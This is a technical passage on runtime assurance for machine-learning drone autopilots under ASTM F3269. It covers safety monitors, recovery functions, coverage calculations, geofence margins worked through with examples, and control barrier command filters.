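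A range check would not notice a magnetometer that had stuck at 90 degrees. Dynamic consistency checking might, because it compares independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. In a steady, level, coordinated turn, an aeroplane's rate of turn depends on its bank angle φ, its airspeed V and the acceleration of gravity g:

rate of turn = g tan φ / V

At 20 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the drone turns at about 16 degrees per second. If the other sensors show it in such a turn for three seconds, its heading should have changed by nearly 50 degrees. If the magnetometer still reads 90 degrees, at least one sensor is wrong. The comparison doesn't reveal which one, so the designer may need another independent source, such as the direction of travel from satellite navigation. The tolerance also has to allow for gusts and sensor noise.

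Drones that avoid other aircraft need a similar check on those aircraft's position broadcasts, known as ADS-B, because a faulty or malicious transmitter can report a false position. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor that compares each broadcast with an independent surveillance sensor on the drone. Under the RTCA requirements they use, the broadcast and the sensor must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in range and 200 feet in altitude, based on measurements no more than 250 milliseconds apart. The tolerance on bearing grows from 0.8 degrees beyond 14 nautical miles to 14 degrees just beyond one nautical mile, because the same error in position makes a larger angle when the other aircraft is closer. The monitor must repeat the comparison every ten seconds, during which two aircraft closing at the assumed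 maximum of 600 knots get about 1.7 nautical miles closer. The drone may manoeuvre automatically only in response to broadcasts that have passed this check.

These checks protect only against the errors they can detect. A magnetometer that drifts by a degree a minute could pass both kinds of check for a long time. The safety case must therefore list the ways each sensor can fail, the check that catches each failure, and the largest error that could go undetected. The designer has to allow for that error when setting the trigger threshold.

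### Watching the aircraft or watching the commands

A monitor that compares the drone's position and speed with the field boundary can respond to a gust as well as to a bad command. It stays valid when the company retrains the network, and it suits the limits that authorities place on operations, such as area, altitude, speed and flight time. However, it can detect a problem only after the drone starts moving the wrong way, so the drone needs more room to recover.

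A monitor that checks the network's commands can block a command to roll upside down before the ailerons move, but it needs a model of what each command will do. A long series of gentle left turns may take the drone out of the field even though no single command looks unsafe. SM-004 requires the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, so a designer who monitors only commands has to show how they determine that state. This relationship may be simple enough to analyse for a function that sets the fuel flow to an engine, but whether an aircraft crosses a boundary several minutes' flight away depends on the wind and on every command in between.

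Watching the aircraft is therefore the better starting point for this drone, but watching commands as well helps determine when the monitor should return control to the network. Once the recovery function is flying, the aircraft's behaviour reveals little about the network. The drone may be safely back in the middle of the field while the network is still commanding it towards the boundary. If the monitor returns control based on position alone, control may switch repeatedly between the network and the recovery function, which ASTM recommends that designers prevent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes "latched" designs, which keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time or a human operator's approval.

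Monitoring commands also creates a risk, because the monitor receives its copy of a command through the input manager while the switch receives the original directly from the network. If the input manager reduced a command for 90 degrees of bank to a permitted 30, the monitor would approve the reduced copy and the switch would pass on the original. ASTM intends the checks to preserve the behaviour of the command, and Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the input manager should not change it. The input manager should therefore mark a bad command value without correcting it.

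*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, describes a monitor that may also watch the complex function's inputs or internal calculations. The list of required checks in SM-003 includes neither, although a designer could add them.

Testing the monitor has an advantage over testing the network, because the monitor has to work whatever the network does. Testers can therefore replace the network with a program that issues the worst commands they can devise. They should count false alarms as well as missed detections. ASTM recommends writing an acceptable false alarm rate into the aircraft's specification. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The drone has no pilot on board,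 but its operator may be just as tempted to turn the monitor off after false alarms make the drone abandon a few surveys.

### Taking over and handing back

When the monitor selects the recovery function, the drone may be banked steeply, flying slowly or already descending. Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify that the recovery function is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor could invoke it. Level flight is the easiest case for a turn-back program, so the company should start its simulations from the combinations of speed, bank, height and wind in which the drone could reach the trigger threshold, and check that every recovery stays within the predefined bounds.

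The switch is simple, but switching can make the command jump. If the network commands 30 degrees of left bank and the recovery function then commands 30 degrees of right bank, the commanded bank jumps by 60 degrees. RTAS-004 requires the designer to prevent harmful effects from such jumps. Limiting how fast the command can change would do this, but the drone would take longer to turn and need a wider margin.

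The designer must also plan for failures of the proven parts. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common software checks: a "heartbeat", which is a regular signal whose absence shows that a component has stopped, and a check that incoming values are reasonable. If the monitor's heartbeat stops, the switch must still have exactly one source, but it may accept selections only from the monitor. The designer could define the monitor's silence as a selection of the recovery function. A similar signal from the recovery function would let the monitor detect whether that function is available. RF-003 only recommends such a report, but it is hard to see how the designer would satisfy RTAS-009, which requires detecting component failures, without one.

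Sometimes a failure makes the recovery itself dangerous. If the F-16's inertial navigation system fails, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required it never to start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. That is reasonable when a pilot on board can still fly the aircraft. On the drone, the same rule would leave the network flying without protection. The company therefore needs another recovery that doesn't depend on the failed sensor, such as an immediate descent over the field.

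A parachute is harder to fit into the architecture because SM-006 requires the monitor to support a return from the recovery function to the complex function, and a drone hanging under a parachute cannot resume its survey. ASTM's (2021) marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the 2017 text explicitly allowed "terminal" recovery functions, which keep control until the flight ends. The 2021 text drops that category, although its best practices acknowledge that a return to the complex function may not be possible or desirable. ASTM expects users to tailor the architecture, so a company using a parachute as its recovery function should reach an early agreement with the authority on how SM-006 applies.

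### Why the protection inherits the assurance level

If the network steers the drone towards people and the monitor misses it, the outcome is the same as if an unprotected autopilot had failed. The protection therefore needs the same rigour as that autopilot would have. In the procedure that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the applicant determines the design assurance level required for the complex function's job and assigns that level to the proven parts. If the job requires level A, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. Torens and colleagues apply the same rule to monitors for air taxis.

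F3269 makes the level produced by the safety assessment mandatory, but only recommends the assessment itself. An applicant gains little by skipping the assessment, because an authority will want to know where the level came from.

The protection can also create hazards. A false alarm that releases a parachute over a motorway could do more harm than the minor flight deviation that triggered it. Brat and Pai recommend that designers identify these hazards and include them in the safety assessment, which may then call for a higher assurance level than the complex function's failures alone would justify.

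Meeting the assurance level can affect the hardware as well as the software. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) assigns level B to the monitor, C to the core flight software and D to the software that coordinates the swarm. The design relies on isolated and redundant hardware to reach level B, and the extra size, weight and power limit it to drones of more than 10 kilograms. The five-kilogram crop drone would be too small for this design, although at level D it would not need as much extra hardware.

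Even a cheap drone needs some separation between the network and its protection. If both run on one processor, a busy or crashed network could stop the monitor from running on time. Brat and Pai recommend that no condition that makes the monitored system fail should also disable the monitor. F3269 recommends partitioning but explicitly excludes hardware and software integration from its scope, so an applicant who meets all its requirements must still address that integration separately. A useful test is to overload and crash the network on the real flight computer while measuring how quickly the monitor responds.

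ASTM warns that protection at the right level does not make a poor network acceptable. The accident rate depends on how often the protection has to intervene, multiplied by the fraction of those interventions that fail. If it has to intervene every hour instead of every 100 hours, that fraction must be 100 times smaller to keep the same accident rate. Brat and Pai add that RTA does not remove the obligation to assure the system it monitors. This limits one of the method's main attractions, which is that the company can design the monitor without knowing the network's inner workings. The company still has to know how often the monitor will need to intervene.

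### Showing that the monitor code is correct

A monitor can fail in two ways. Its specification may be wrong, for example because someone entered the wrong field boundary, or its code may not do what the specification requires. Validation checks the specification against what people need, and verification checks the code against the specification.

Domain experts have to do much of the validation. For verification, the company can follow the usual DO-178C method, which is practical because a monitor is usually far simpler than the function it monitors. A monitor as complicated as the autopilot would be as hard to verify as the autopilot itself. Brat and Pai include the monitor's relative simplicity among the characteristics of trustworthy RTA.

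Another approach is to write the monitor in a specialised language and generate the code automatically. Torens and colleagues use RTLola, in which engineers write equations over streams of incoming readings. They also examined how the generated code could meet DO-178C's objectives, including traceability. RTLola's tools can calculate before flight how much memory the monitor will need. But the monitor's correctness then depends partly on the code generator, because a mistake in the generator can produce a faulty monitor even when the specification is correct.

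*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses for monitors on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot generates C programs, and the researchers' tool, CopilotVerifier, checks each one against its own specification. This is a much smaller job than proving that the generator is always right, and the team completed the project in just under a year.

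One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and turns on the heating when the average falls below 18 degrees. The specification treats the readings as an endless sequence, while the C program stores only five numbers and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier first proves that the stored numbers match the sequence at the start. It then proves that if they match before any step, they also match after it, whatever the next reading is. They therefore always match, and both versions turn on the heating at the same moments. This step-by-step correspondence is called a bisimulation. An automatic solver does the proofs, usually without help from the user.

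The tool found faults in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. In one case, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, although the language defines the answer as 0. A tester who never tried exactly zero would have missed it. The developers have fixed the faults. The team also verified a monitor that detects when a drone has come too close to another aircraft or soon will, and the main proof took less than a second.

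At NASA's Langley Research Center, the team used the tool on monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to the autopilot without a GPS signal. Besides the proof, the team used randomised tests and memory measurements to support claims that the monitors would not crash and would use limited time and memory.

The proof has limits that a safety case should state. It relies on Clang, the compiler that translates the C code, and covers a version compiled with optimisation turned off. It checks that the specification and the program perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, so rounding errors need separate analysis. It would also succeed if the specification put the boundary in the wrong place, because it only checks that the code matches the specification. Scott and colleagues show how to set out the results in Goal Structuring Notation, but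 are still working on a form that auditors will find convincing.

### A person as the recovery function

ASTM envisages that a human may act as the recovery function. Test teams already use a safety pilot, who takes over when an experimental aircraft behaves incorrectly, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe this pilot as a common "catch-all" recovery function. The arrangement suits a short test flight, where the pilot is alert, has a clear view and expects trouble, but routine operations do not offer the same conditions.

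There is also a tension in the standard. A recovery function must be assured, but when ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example, it treats the pilot as the unassured function. It explains that a licence is a form of pedigree but does not fully address the ways in which people fail. An applicant who wants to rely on a person therefore needs more evidence than a licence, and the requirements for recovery functions show what kind:

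- **Attention:** RF-002 requires a command to be available at the moment of selection. Someone who has watched uneventful flights for three hours, or is dealing with another drone, may not be ready to give one.
- **Response time:** RTAS-003 covers every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If a remote pilot takes eight seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act, and the radio link adds one more, the drone travels 180 metres before anything changes. An automatic recovery that starts in a tenth of a second uses two metres.
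- **Lost link:** A remote pilot without a working link is not available at all. The same fault may even cause both problems, as when a network steers the drone behind a hill and out of radio range.

The company can measure the pilot's response times in realistic trials, with long quiet periods before the alarm, and should design for the slow responses instead of the average. Training cannot solve the problem of a lost link, so the drone needs an automatic recovery function on board. With that in place, the pilot is better used as a second layer. Nagarajan and colleagues describe such an arrangement for a machine-learning autopilot on a piloted aeroplane, where an automatic recovery function acts first and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

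An incident in May 2016 shows the danger of relying only on people as a backup. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed the student three times to recover, but could not fly the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A remote supervisor whose command link has failed is in much the same position as that instructor.

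### From the standard's text to testable requirements

Many of the standard's requirements are too general to test directly. SM-004, for example, covers any behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, so the designer first has to decide what the safe state is and which behaviours matter. Under ASTM's three-step process, the designer turns the standard's text into specific requirements, puts them into the drone's specification, and then verifies and validates them.

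The table shows how this might work for four of the standard's requirements. The figures are illustrative.

| F3269 requirement | Requirement in the drone's specification | Test |
|---|---|---|
| IM-002, condition unassured data | The input manager shall mark any heading above 360 degrees as invalid. | Send headings of 360, 361 and 70,000. |
| SM-005, activate a recovery function | The monitor shall select the turn-back function within 100 milliseconds of the drone crossing the trigger threshold. | Simulate crossings at different speeds and angles, and measure the delay. |
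| RF-002, have a command available | The turn-back function shall produce a new command every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it has control. | Record its output through a whole flight and look for gaps. |
| RS-001, take selections only from the monitor | The switch shall ignore selection messages from any other source. | Send false messages from the network's computer. |

Passing these tests verifies that the drone meets its specification but does not validate the figures in the specification. A monitor that always reacts within 100 milliseconds is still too slow if the drone needs it to react within 80. The required reaction time depends on where the designer sets the trigger threshold and how much room the drone needs to turn.

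## Setting the safe bounds and the point of intervention

The trigger threshold has to leave the drone enough room to recover. How much room that is depends on the aircraft, the wind and the recovery manoeuvre, so a designer who follows F3269 sets the threshold last:

1. State what "safe" means for the Larger System, here the drone.
2. Turn that statement into predefined bounds that a monitor can measure, such as a fence line and a ceiling.
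3. For each recovery function, work out the conditions in which it can keep the drone within the bounds.
4. For each monitor, work out the conditions in which it can detect trouble.
5. Combine the results to find the RTA coverage.
6. Forbid operation outside the coverage.
7. Set the trigger threshold far enough inside the bounds for the recovery to succeed.

ASTM defines the safe state as a condition in which the Larger System is within acceptable limits, which the designer sets. These limits need not require the aircraft to survive. A drone that comes down by parachute may be in a safe state if it lands in an empty wheat field, but not if it lands on a motorway.

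Any crossing of the predefined bounds counts as a failure of the run-time assurance (RTA) system, even if the drone returns a second later. If a geofence follows a property line with an empty wheat field beyond it, some crossings will therefore count as failures even though they endangered nobody. But if the geofence runs along the edge of a motorway, a drone that loses power just inside it could glide onto the road. The bounds may move during flight, as a minimum distance from another aircraft does, provided the designer has fixed the rule beforehand.

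### The coverage formula

ASTM gives a formula for step 5. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor works. In both cases the designer must be able to assure this before flight. The coverage C is then:

C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The symbol ∪ joins sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. A combination of speed, height, wind and other conditions is therefore covered if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work under it.

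The formula can give too generous an answer. Suppose a drone has two monitors, each of which selects its own recovery:

| Part | Works in winds up to | Selects |
|---|---|---|
| Fence monitor | 20 m/s | Turn-back function |
| Stall monitor | 10 m/s | Parachute |
| Turn-back function | 10 m/s | – |
| Parachute | 20 m/s | – |

The formula gives coverage in winds of up to 20 metres per second, because the fence monitor and the parachute both work up to that speed. Suppose the network steers the drone towards the fence in a wind of 15 metres per second. The fence monitor detects this and selects the turn-back function, which cannot keep the drone inside the fence in that wind. The parachute could, but it is selected only by the stall monitor, which does not work in a wind that strong. The drone therefore crosses the fence even though the wind was within the calculated coverage.

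Nagarajan and colleagues describe a stricter condition. At each operating point, there must be a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function. To apply it, the designer pairs each monitor with the recovery it selects, finds where both work, and joins the results:

C = (M₁ ∩ R₁) ∪ (M₂ ∩ R₂)

This gives a limit of 10 metres per second, half the previous answer. The published formula is equivalent to pairing every monitor with every recovery function, including pairs that the designer never connected. If the company changes the fence monitor so that it selects the parachute in stronger winds, the limit does become 20 metres per second.

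SM-005 partly covers this gap by requiring a suitable recovery function, but the operating limit still comes from the published formula. A reviewer should therefore ask for the paired calculation. Repeating it for each predefined bound also helps, because otherwise a working stall monitor could count towards coverage in conditions where no monitor is checking the fence.

Once the coverage is known, the designer compares it with the conditions in which the drone is meant to fly. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must close any gap with new monitors or recovery functions, or prohibit flight there. A gap can split the coverage into separate regions. For example, if a parachute needs at least 50 metres of height and an immediate landing is safe only below 10 metres, the drone cannot climb from one region to the other without leaving the coverage. It needs a third recovery function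 for the heights between, or it cannot take off.

A rule in the manual is also not enough to keep the drone from operating outside the coverage, because the wind can rise after take-off. The drone needs to measure the wind, or the operator needs a forecast with enough margin, and the drone must land before the wind reaches the limit.

### Finding the states from which recovery is possible

Step 3 is usually the hardest. A drone 10 metres inside the fence, flying straight at it at 30 metres per second, is within its bounds, but no manoeuvre can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the "constraint set", every state that satisfies the limits now, from a "safe set", states from which a given controller will keep the aircraft within those limits. Reachability analysis finds safe sets by calculating where the aircraft can go from each state, given its dynamics and the limits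 of its controls.

For a multirotor drone that brakes in a straight line, the calculation is short. If it can slow down at a metres per second squared and is d metres from the fence, its highest safe speed is:

v = √(2ad)

If a drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared and has 50 metres in which to stop, its speed limit is 20 metres per second. At 21 metres per second it needs about 55 metres, so it can no longer stop in time.

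A fixed-wing drone has to turn to stay inside a boundary. Hobbs and colleagues work out the safe set for a vehicle that flies at constant speed and whose recovery function always turns the same way. If the vehicle is heading straight for the boundary, it needs one turn radius of room. If it is flying along the boundary, it needs no room when the recovery function turns it away, but two radii when the turn takes it towards the boundary and all the way round. A recovery function that chooses the shorter way never needs more than one radius. The largest possible safe set, called the viability kernel, includes every state from which some permitted control would keep the vehicle safe, but a designer can rely only on manoeuvres that the recovery function actually performs.

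The designer can do these calculations before flight or have the monitor do them in flight. Calculating in advance leaves the monitor with a simple check, but the work grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing position (two variables), height, heading, bank and speed into 100 steps each gives 10¹² combinations. Designers often simplify the problem by using a safe set smaller than the true one, which keeps the aircraft out of some airspace it could safely use.

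In flight, the monitor can simulate the recovery from the drone's current state. It checks that the simulated path stays within the bounds and ends somewhere the drone can remain indefinitely, such as a circle at constant height. This method is easier to adapt to a new fence, but the simulation becomes part of the monitor and must meet the monitor's assurance level. The monitor also checks only separate points along the path. At 30 metres per second, half-second steps put these points 15 metres apart, and the drone could cross a corner of the fence between them. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions may be more sensitive to noise, and that a guarantee is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. The designer should therefore calculate with the worst permitted wind and the slowest expected response.

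### Four ways a flight can go

The threshold and the bounds divide the drone's states into regions. Inside the threshold is the nominal region, where the network normally flies. Between the threshold and the bounds is the recovery region, where a recovery function flies. ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which start with the network in control inside the threshold:

| Scenario | What happens to the drone | Result |
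|---|---|---|
| a | It stays inside the threshold. | The network keeps control. |
| b | It crosses the threshold, and the recovery function brings it back. | The network regains control. |
| c | It crosses the threshold and stays between the threshold and the fence, or the network's commands remain unacceptable. | The recovery function keeps control, and the drone is safe. |
| d | It crosses the threshold and then the fence. | The RTA system has failed. |

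The standard describes these scenarios mainly in terms of the switch's output, but for a geofence the drone's position is what matters. Scenario c is a success for safety even though it ends the survey.

ASTM accounts for cases where the drone crosses both the threshold and the bounds within a single time step. If the monitor checks the position once a second and the recovery region is 25 metres wide, a drone flying at 30 metres per second can go from the nominal region to failure between two checks. ASTM also recommends estimating whether and when the drone might cross each limit, even during normal operation, and using the estimates to set margins.

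### A geofence worked through

Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 30 metres per second inside a square fence with 2-kilometre sides. When it crosses the threshold, the recovery function banks it at 45 degrees and turns it back in the shorter direction. The threshold must allow for the worst case, in which the drone is flying straight at the fence.

Of the delays that RTAS-003 covers, those before the full turn begins add up to 1.8 seconds in this example:

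- The position reading may be 0.2 seconds old.
- The monitor takes 0.1 seconds to reach a decision.
- The switch and the recovery function take another 0.1 seconds to respond.
- The drone may be banked the wrong way and needs 1.4 seconds to roll to 45 degrees on the other side.

The drone covers 30 × 1.8 = 54 metres in this time. The radius r of the turn depends on the airspeed V, the bank angle φ and the acceleration of gravity g:

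r = V² / (g tan φ) = 30² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 92 metres

The threshold has to be 54 + 92 + 5 = 151 metres inside the fence, where the 5 metres allows for the largest position error that could go undetected.

A wind of 5 metres per second towards the fence raises the drone's ground speed to 35 metres per second, so it covers 63 metres during the delay. After turning through 90 degrees, the drone points along the fence, but the wind is still carrying it outwards, so it has to turn through nearly 100 degrees before it stops getting closer. This takes 5.3 seconds, in which the turn takes it 90 metres towards the fence and the wind adds 27.

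| | Calm air | Wind towards the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 54 m | 63 m |
| Distance covered towards the fence in the turn | 92 m | 117 m |
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m |
| Distance from threshold to fence | 151 m | 185 m |
| Share of the square inside the threshold | 72% | 66% |

The percentages assume the same margin on all four sides, since the wind could blow towards any of them. In the windy case, the usable square has sides of 2,000 − 2 × 185 = 1,630 metres, or 66% of the original area. A designer who allowed for the wind during the delay but not during the turn would calculate a margin of 160 metres, and the drone could cross the fence by 25 metres.

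The margins take up a larger share of a small field. In a square field with sides of 400 metres, the same margins would leave a usable square only 30 metres across, which the drone would cross in about a second. Slowing the drone reduces the margins much more than improving its position sensor. At 20 metres per second in calm air, the delay and the turn together need 77 metres instead of 146, while a perfect sensor would reduce the margin by only 5 metres.

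A real calculation has more terms. The German government's drone planning tool, described in dipul's *Volume planner instructions*, has separate entries for satellite positioning error, position-holding error, map error, reaction time, maximum speed, roll angle and wind, plus any extra distance the operator wants. Map error is easy to forget, but even a drone with an exact position fix can cross the intended boundary if the fence is drawn in the wrong place. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2025) specifies verification methods and pass criteria for functions that keep a drone inside a volume, which Europe calls "geocaging". It also covers the information manufacturers must supply, including expected errors.

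### The price of intervening too early or too late

Moving the threshold inwards protects against errors in the calculation, but it reduces the usable airspace and causes more takeovers, some of them false alarms. Suppose the receiver supplies five positions a second, and one in 10,000 is wrong by enough to put the drone on the far side of the threshold. A monitor that acts on a single reading would start nearly two unnecessary recoveries an hour. False alarms would be rarer with a threshold closer to the fence, because it would take a larger error to trigger one.

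The monitor could instead wait for three bad readings in a row. This would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but a signal reflected from a building can produce the same error for several seconds. The wait also adds 0.4 seconds to the delay, so in the windy case the threshold has to move another 14 metres inwards, which reduces the usable share of the square from 66% to 64%.

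Repeated switching is a greater danger if the network is persistently wrong and the monitor returns control based only on the drone's position. In calm air, each recovery takes about 13 seconds and the network then takes another 10 to turn back towards the fence, so the monitor has to intervene more than 150 times an hour. If the protection fails once in 1,000 interventions, the drone will leave its area about every six hours.

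A common remedy is to return control only when the drone is well inside the threshold, for example 300 metres from the fence. This prevents rapid switching when the drone flies along the threshold, but here it only lengthens the cycle to about 33 seconds. A limit on the number of takeovers would work better. For example, the recovery function could keep control after the third takeover and land the drone.

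Intervening 120 metres from the fence instead of 151 would raise the usable share of the square from 72% to 77% in calm air, but a drone flying straight at the fence could then cross it by up to 31 metres. A test team could miss this problem if it flew only approaches at 30 degrees from the perpendicular, because a drone needs only 98 metres to recover at that angle.

A threshold that changes with the conditions can recover some of the lost airspace. With a known steady wind of 5 metres per second towards the east fence, the drone needs 185 metres there, 151 metres on the north and south sides, and 119 metres on the west. This raises the usable share from 66% to 72%. The monitor could also account for the direction of flight. A drone flying parallel to the fence in calm air needs about 36 metres, even if the network turns it towards the fence at 45 degrees of bank for the whole delay.

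Adjusting the threshold for wind makes the wind measurement a safety-critical input, so the input manager has to check it, and the designer has to allow for gusts that arrive after the measurement. ASTM notes that variable thresholds need continual recalculation, may be imprecise, and may need an extra safety margin. That margin could cancel much of the gain, so a fixed threshold is often the better choice where the drone has plenty of space.

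### The margins in an approved operation

A drone operation in the German state of Saxony shows how large the margins can be in practice. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes flights by an eight-kilogram tilt-wing drone, which can hover like a multirotor or cruise like an aeroplane. The authority approved an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, and the drone flew more than 10,000 kilometres there in July 2023.

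The approval used the layers that SORA prescribes, which resemble the regions in F3269. The drone normally stays in the "flight geography". If it enters the surrounding "contingency volume", it must return at once, and if it flies beyond that volume, the flight must end. A "ground risk buffer" outside both covers the area where the drone might come down. The inner edge of the contingency volume therefore serves as the trigger threshold, although a remote pilot supervised these flights.

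To reach more survey sites, the operator defined three overlapping areas. In the fastest, the drone could fly at 25 metres per second and up to 110 metres high, but the edge of the flight geography had to be about 320 metres from any populated area. In the other two, the drone had to fly lower and more slowly, and the required distance fell to about 160 and 80 metres. These distances include the ground risk buffer, so they are not directly comparable with the 151 metres in the example above. In the slowest area, the drone could only hover or fly like a multirotor, which used more energy and substantially reduced its range.

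The assumptions about the aircraft also mattered. The German authority's guidelines assumed a maximum roll angle of 30 degrees, but this drone could reach 40, which reduces its turn radius at 25 metres per second from 110 to 76 metres. The guidelines also assumed a climb angle of 45 degrees, but the drone could climb at no more than 32. A drone that climbs less steeply overshoots a ceiling by less. Using Baader and colleagues' formulas and a reaction time of one second, the height needed to level off falls from 36 to 23 metres. An applicant can gain useful airspace by replacing general assumptions with measurements, but an aircraft that turns or responds less well than the guidelines assume needs a larger margin.

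### ALAADy, a geofence for a cargo drone

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a geofence for a much heavier aircraft in its project ALAADy (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery). Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2020), in *Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring*, describe a plan to carry about a tonne of cargo over 600 kilometres, at low altitude and over sparsely populated areas. The smaller demonstrator is, according to DLR, a 450-kilogram gyrocopter (an aircraft with a free-spinning rotor in place of wings) meant to carry up to 200 kilograms. The geofence design also became one of the worked examples in the second edition of F3269.

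The project's choice of safe state shaped the rest of the design. Over empty land, the aircraft is safe if it comes down inside the fence, even if it is damaged. DLR's *Realisation of a prototype* describes a crash as a possible economic risk, separate from the safety of the operation. An expensive cargo flight can therefore crash inside the fence without the RTA system having failed.

Torens and colleagues derive requirements for the geofence from this:

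- **Buffer:** The system calculates the distance to the fence from worst-case assumptions about speed, altitude, weather and the way the flight would end. It then adjusts the buffer during flight to make more of the area usable.
- **Independence:** The geofence runs on separate hardware, so that no single failure can cause a breach.
- **Recovery:** The last resort is to end the flight, with an emergency parachute to reduce the force of impact. The system may try another manoeuvre first, such as a turn.
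- **Pilot:** The system contains the aircraft even if the pilot does nothing.
- **Crossing:** The aircraft may pass between adjacent areas with different rules if it meets set conditions, such as a stable radio link and the pilot's authorisation.

The turn would save many aircraft, but Torens and colleagues count this as an economic benefit, since the parachute already provides containment. The turn also requires another threshold further inside the fence, so that the aircraft has room to try it and still end the flight in time if it fails. The threshold must also move further inwards for every second the pilot is given to respond.

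A parachute descent also needs lateral room. An aircraft that opens its parachute at a height of 100 metres and descends at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to land. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it drifts 100 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers before the parachute opens. Baader and colleagues considered adding a parachute to their drone and expected that it would allow smaller no-fly zones but require larger lateral margins.

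Because of these effects, Torens and colleagues reject a simple rule such as making the buffer as wide as the flight altitude. At 100 metres, that rule gives a 100-metre buffer whatever the speed or wind, but the 30-metre-per-second drone needs 151 metres to turn back in calm air. A buffer based on the worst case for every possible operation would be safe but might be too large to be practical, so the project calculated the buffer for each operation.

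For flights next to sensitive areas, the version of SORA that the project used set a target of keeping the probability of leaving the operational volume below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If the autopilot headed for the edge once in 100 hours, the geofence could fail no more than once in 100 interventions. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the team would need about 300 representative recoveries without a failure. The team could simulate most of them if flight tests had confirmed the simulation's assumptions about delays, turn performance and parachute drift.

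Published support for the geofence relies on work such as *Safe Operation Monitoring for Specific Category Unmanned Aircraft* (Schirmer and Torens, 2021), which presents an algorithm for calculating the buffer and checking the fence, with a formal specification and simulation results. The algorithm can run many checks in parallel, which matters on a long route where the fence may have thousands of edges. In the early flight tests at DLR's Cochstedt test centre, the team controlled the gyrocopter manually by radio (DLR, 2019). The flights tested the safety measures and components in the air, but because a person was steering, they could not show how often an automatic flight would need the geofence.

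## Choosing between a backup controller and a command filter

In the geofence examples, as in the original Simplex design, the backup controller replaces the network's command with its own when it takes over. A command filter instead changes the network's command by the least amount that keeps the aircraft safe. Suppose the network follows a crop row correctly but climbs towards an altitude limit. A backup controller might abandon the row and turn for the middle of the field, while a command filter would reduce the climb and leave the steering unchanged.

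### The barrier condition

The designer of a filter starts with a function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, such as its position, speed and attitude. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a drone at altitude z under a 120-metre ceiling, the simplest choice is h = 120 − z.

The filter accepts a command u only if it satisfies the barrier condition:

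ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition allows no further decrease. Further inside, h may decrease at a rate of at most αh, so the limit tightens as the margin shrinks. Even if the drone always used the full allowance, its margin would shrink as e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. If at every point in the safe set some permitted command satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

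At each time step, the filter solves an optimisation:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all permitted commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The network's command is u_des. If u_des satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest command that does. For most aircraft models, ḣ depends linearly on u, so finding that command is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with well-understood solvers. Hobbs and colleagues call the method active set invariance filtering.

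### A ceiling at 120 metres

If the command u is a climb rate that the drone follows instantly, then ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ α(120 − z). The table uses α = 0.5 per second and a network that always commands a climb rate of 5 metres per second.

| Altitude | Margin h | Highest permitted climb rate | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 110 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
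| 114 m | 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 118 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 120 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

With one command and one limit, the optimisation just takes the smaller of two numbers. The drone starts to slow at 110 metres and is at about 118.6 metres four seconds later. A smaller α makes the filter act earlier and more gently. With α at 0.1, the filter would start to reduce the climb rate at 70 metres, and with α at 2, it would start at 117.5 metres.

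No real drone can change its climb rate instantly. With the larger value, α = 2, the condition initially requires a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. A drone that can decelerate at only 3 needs 4.2 metres to stop climbing, so it would overshoot the ceiling by 1.7 metres. With α = 0.5, the required deceleration is 2.5, which the drone can achieve.

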